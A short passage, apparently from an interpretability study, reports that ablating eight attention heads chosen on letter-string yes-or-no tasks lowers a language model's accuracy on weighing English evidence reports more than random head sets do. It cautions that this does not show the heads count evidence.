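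The next test used ordinary English, with eight heads chosen only on letter strings with yes-or-no answers. The model read 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and had to say whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Neither chance in selecting the heads on letter strings nor general damage from ablating any eight heads in those layers can explain this drop. But the result doesn't show that the heads count evidence, because heads that help with any yes-or-no answer could produce the same drop.
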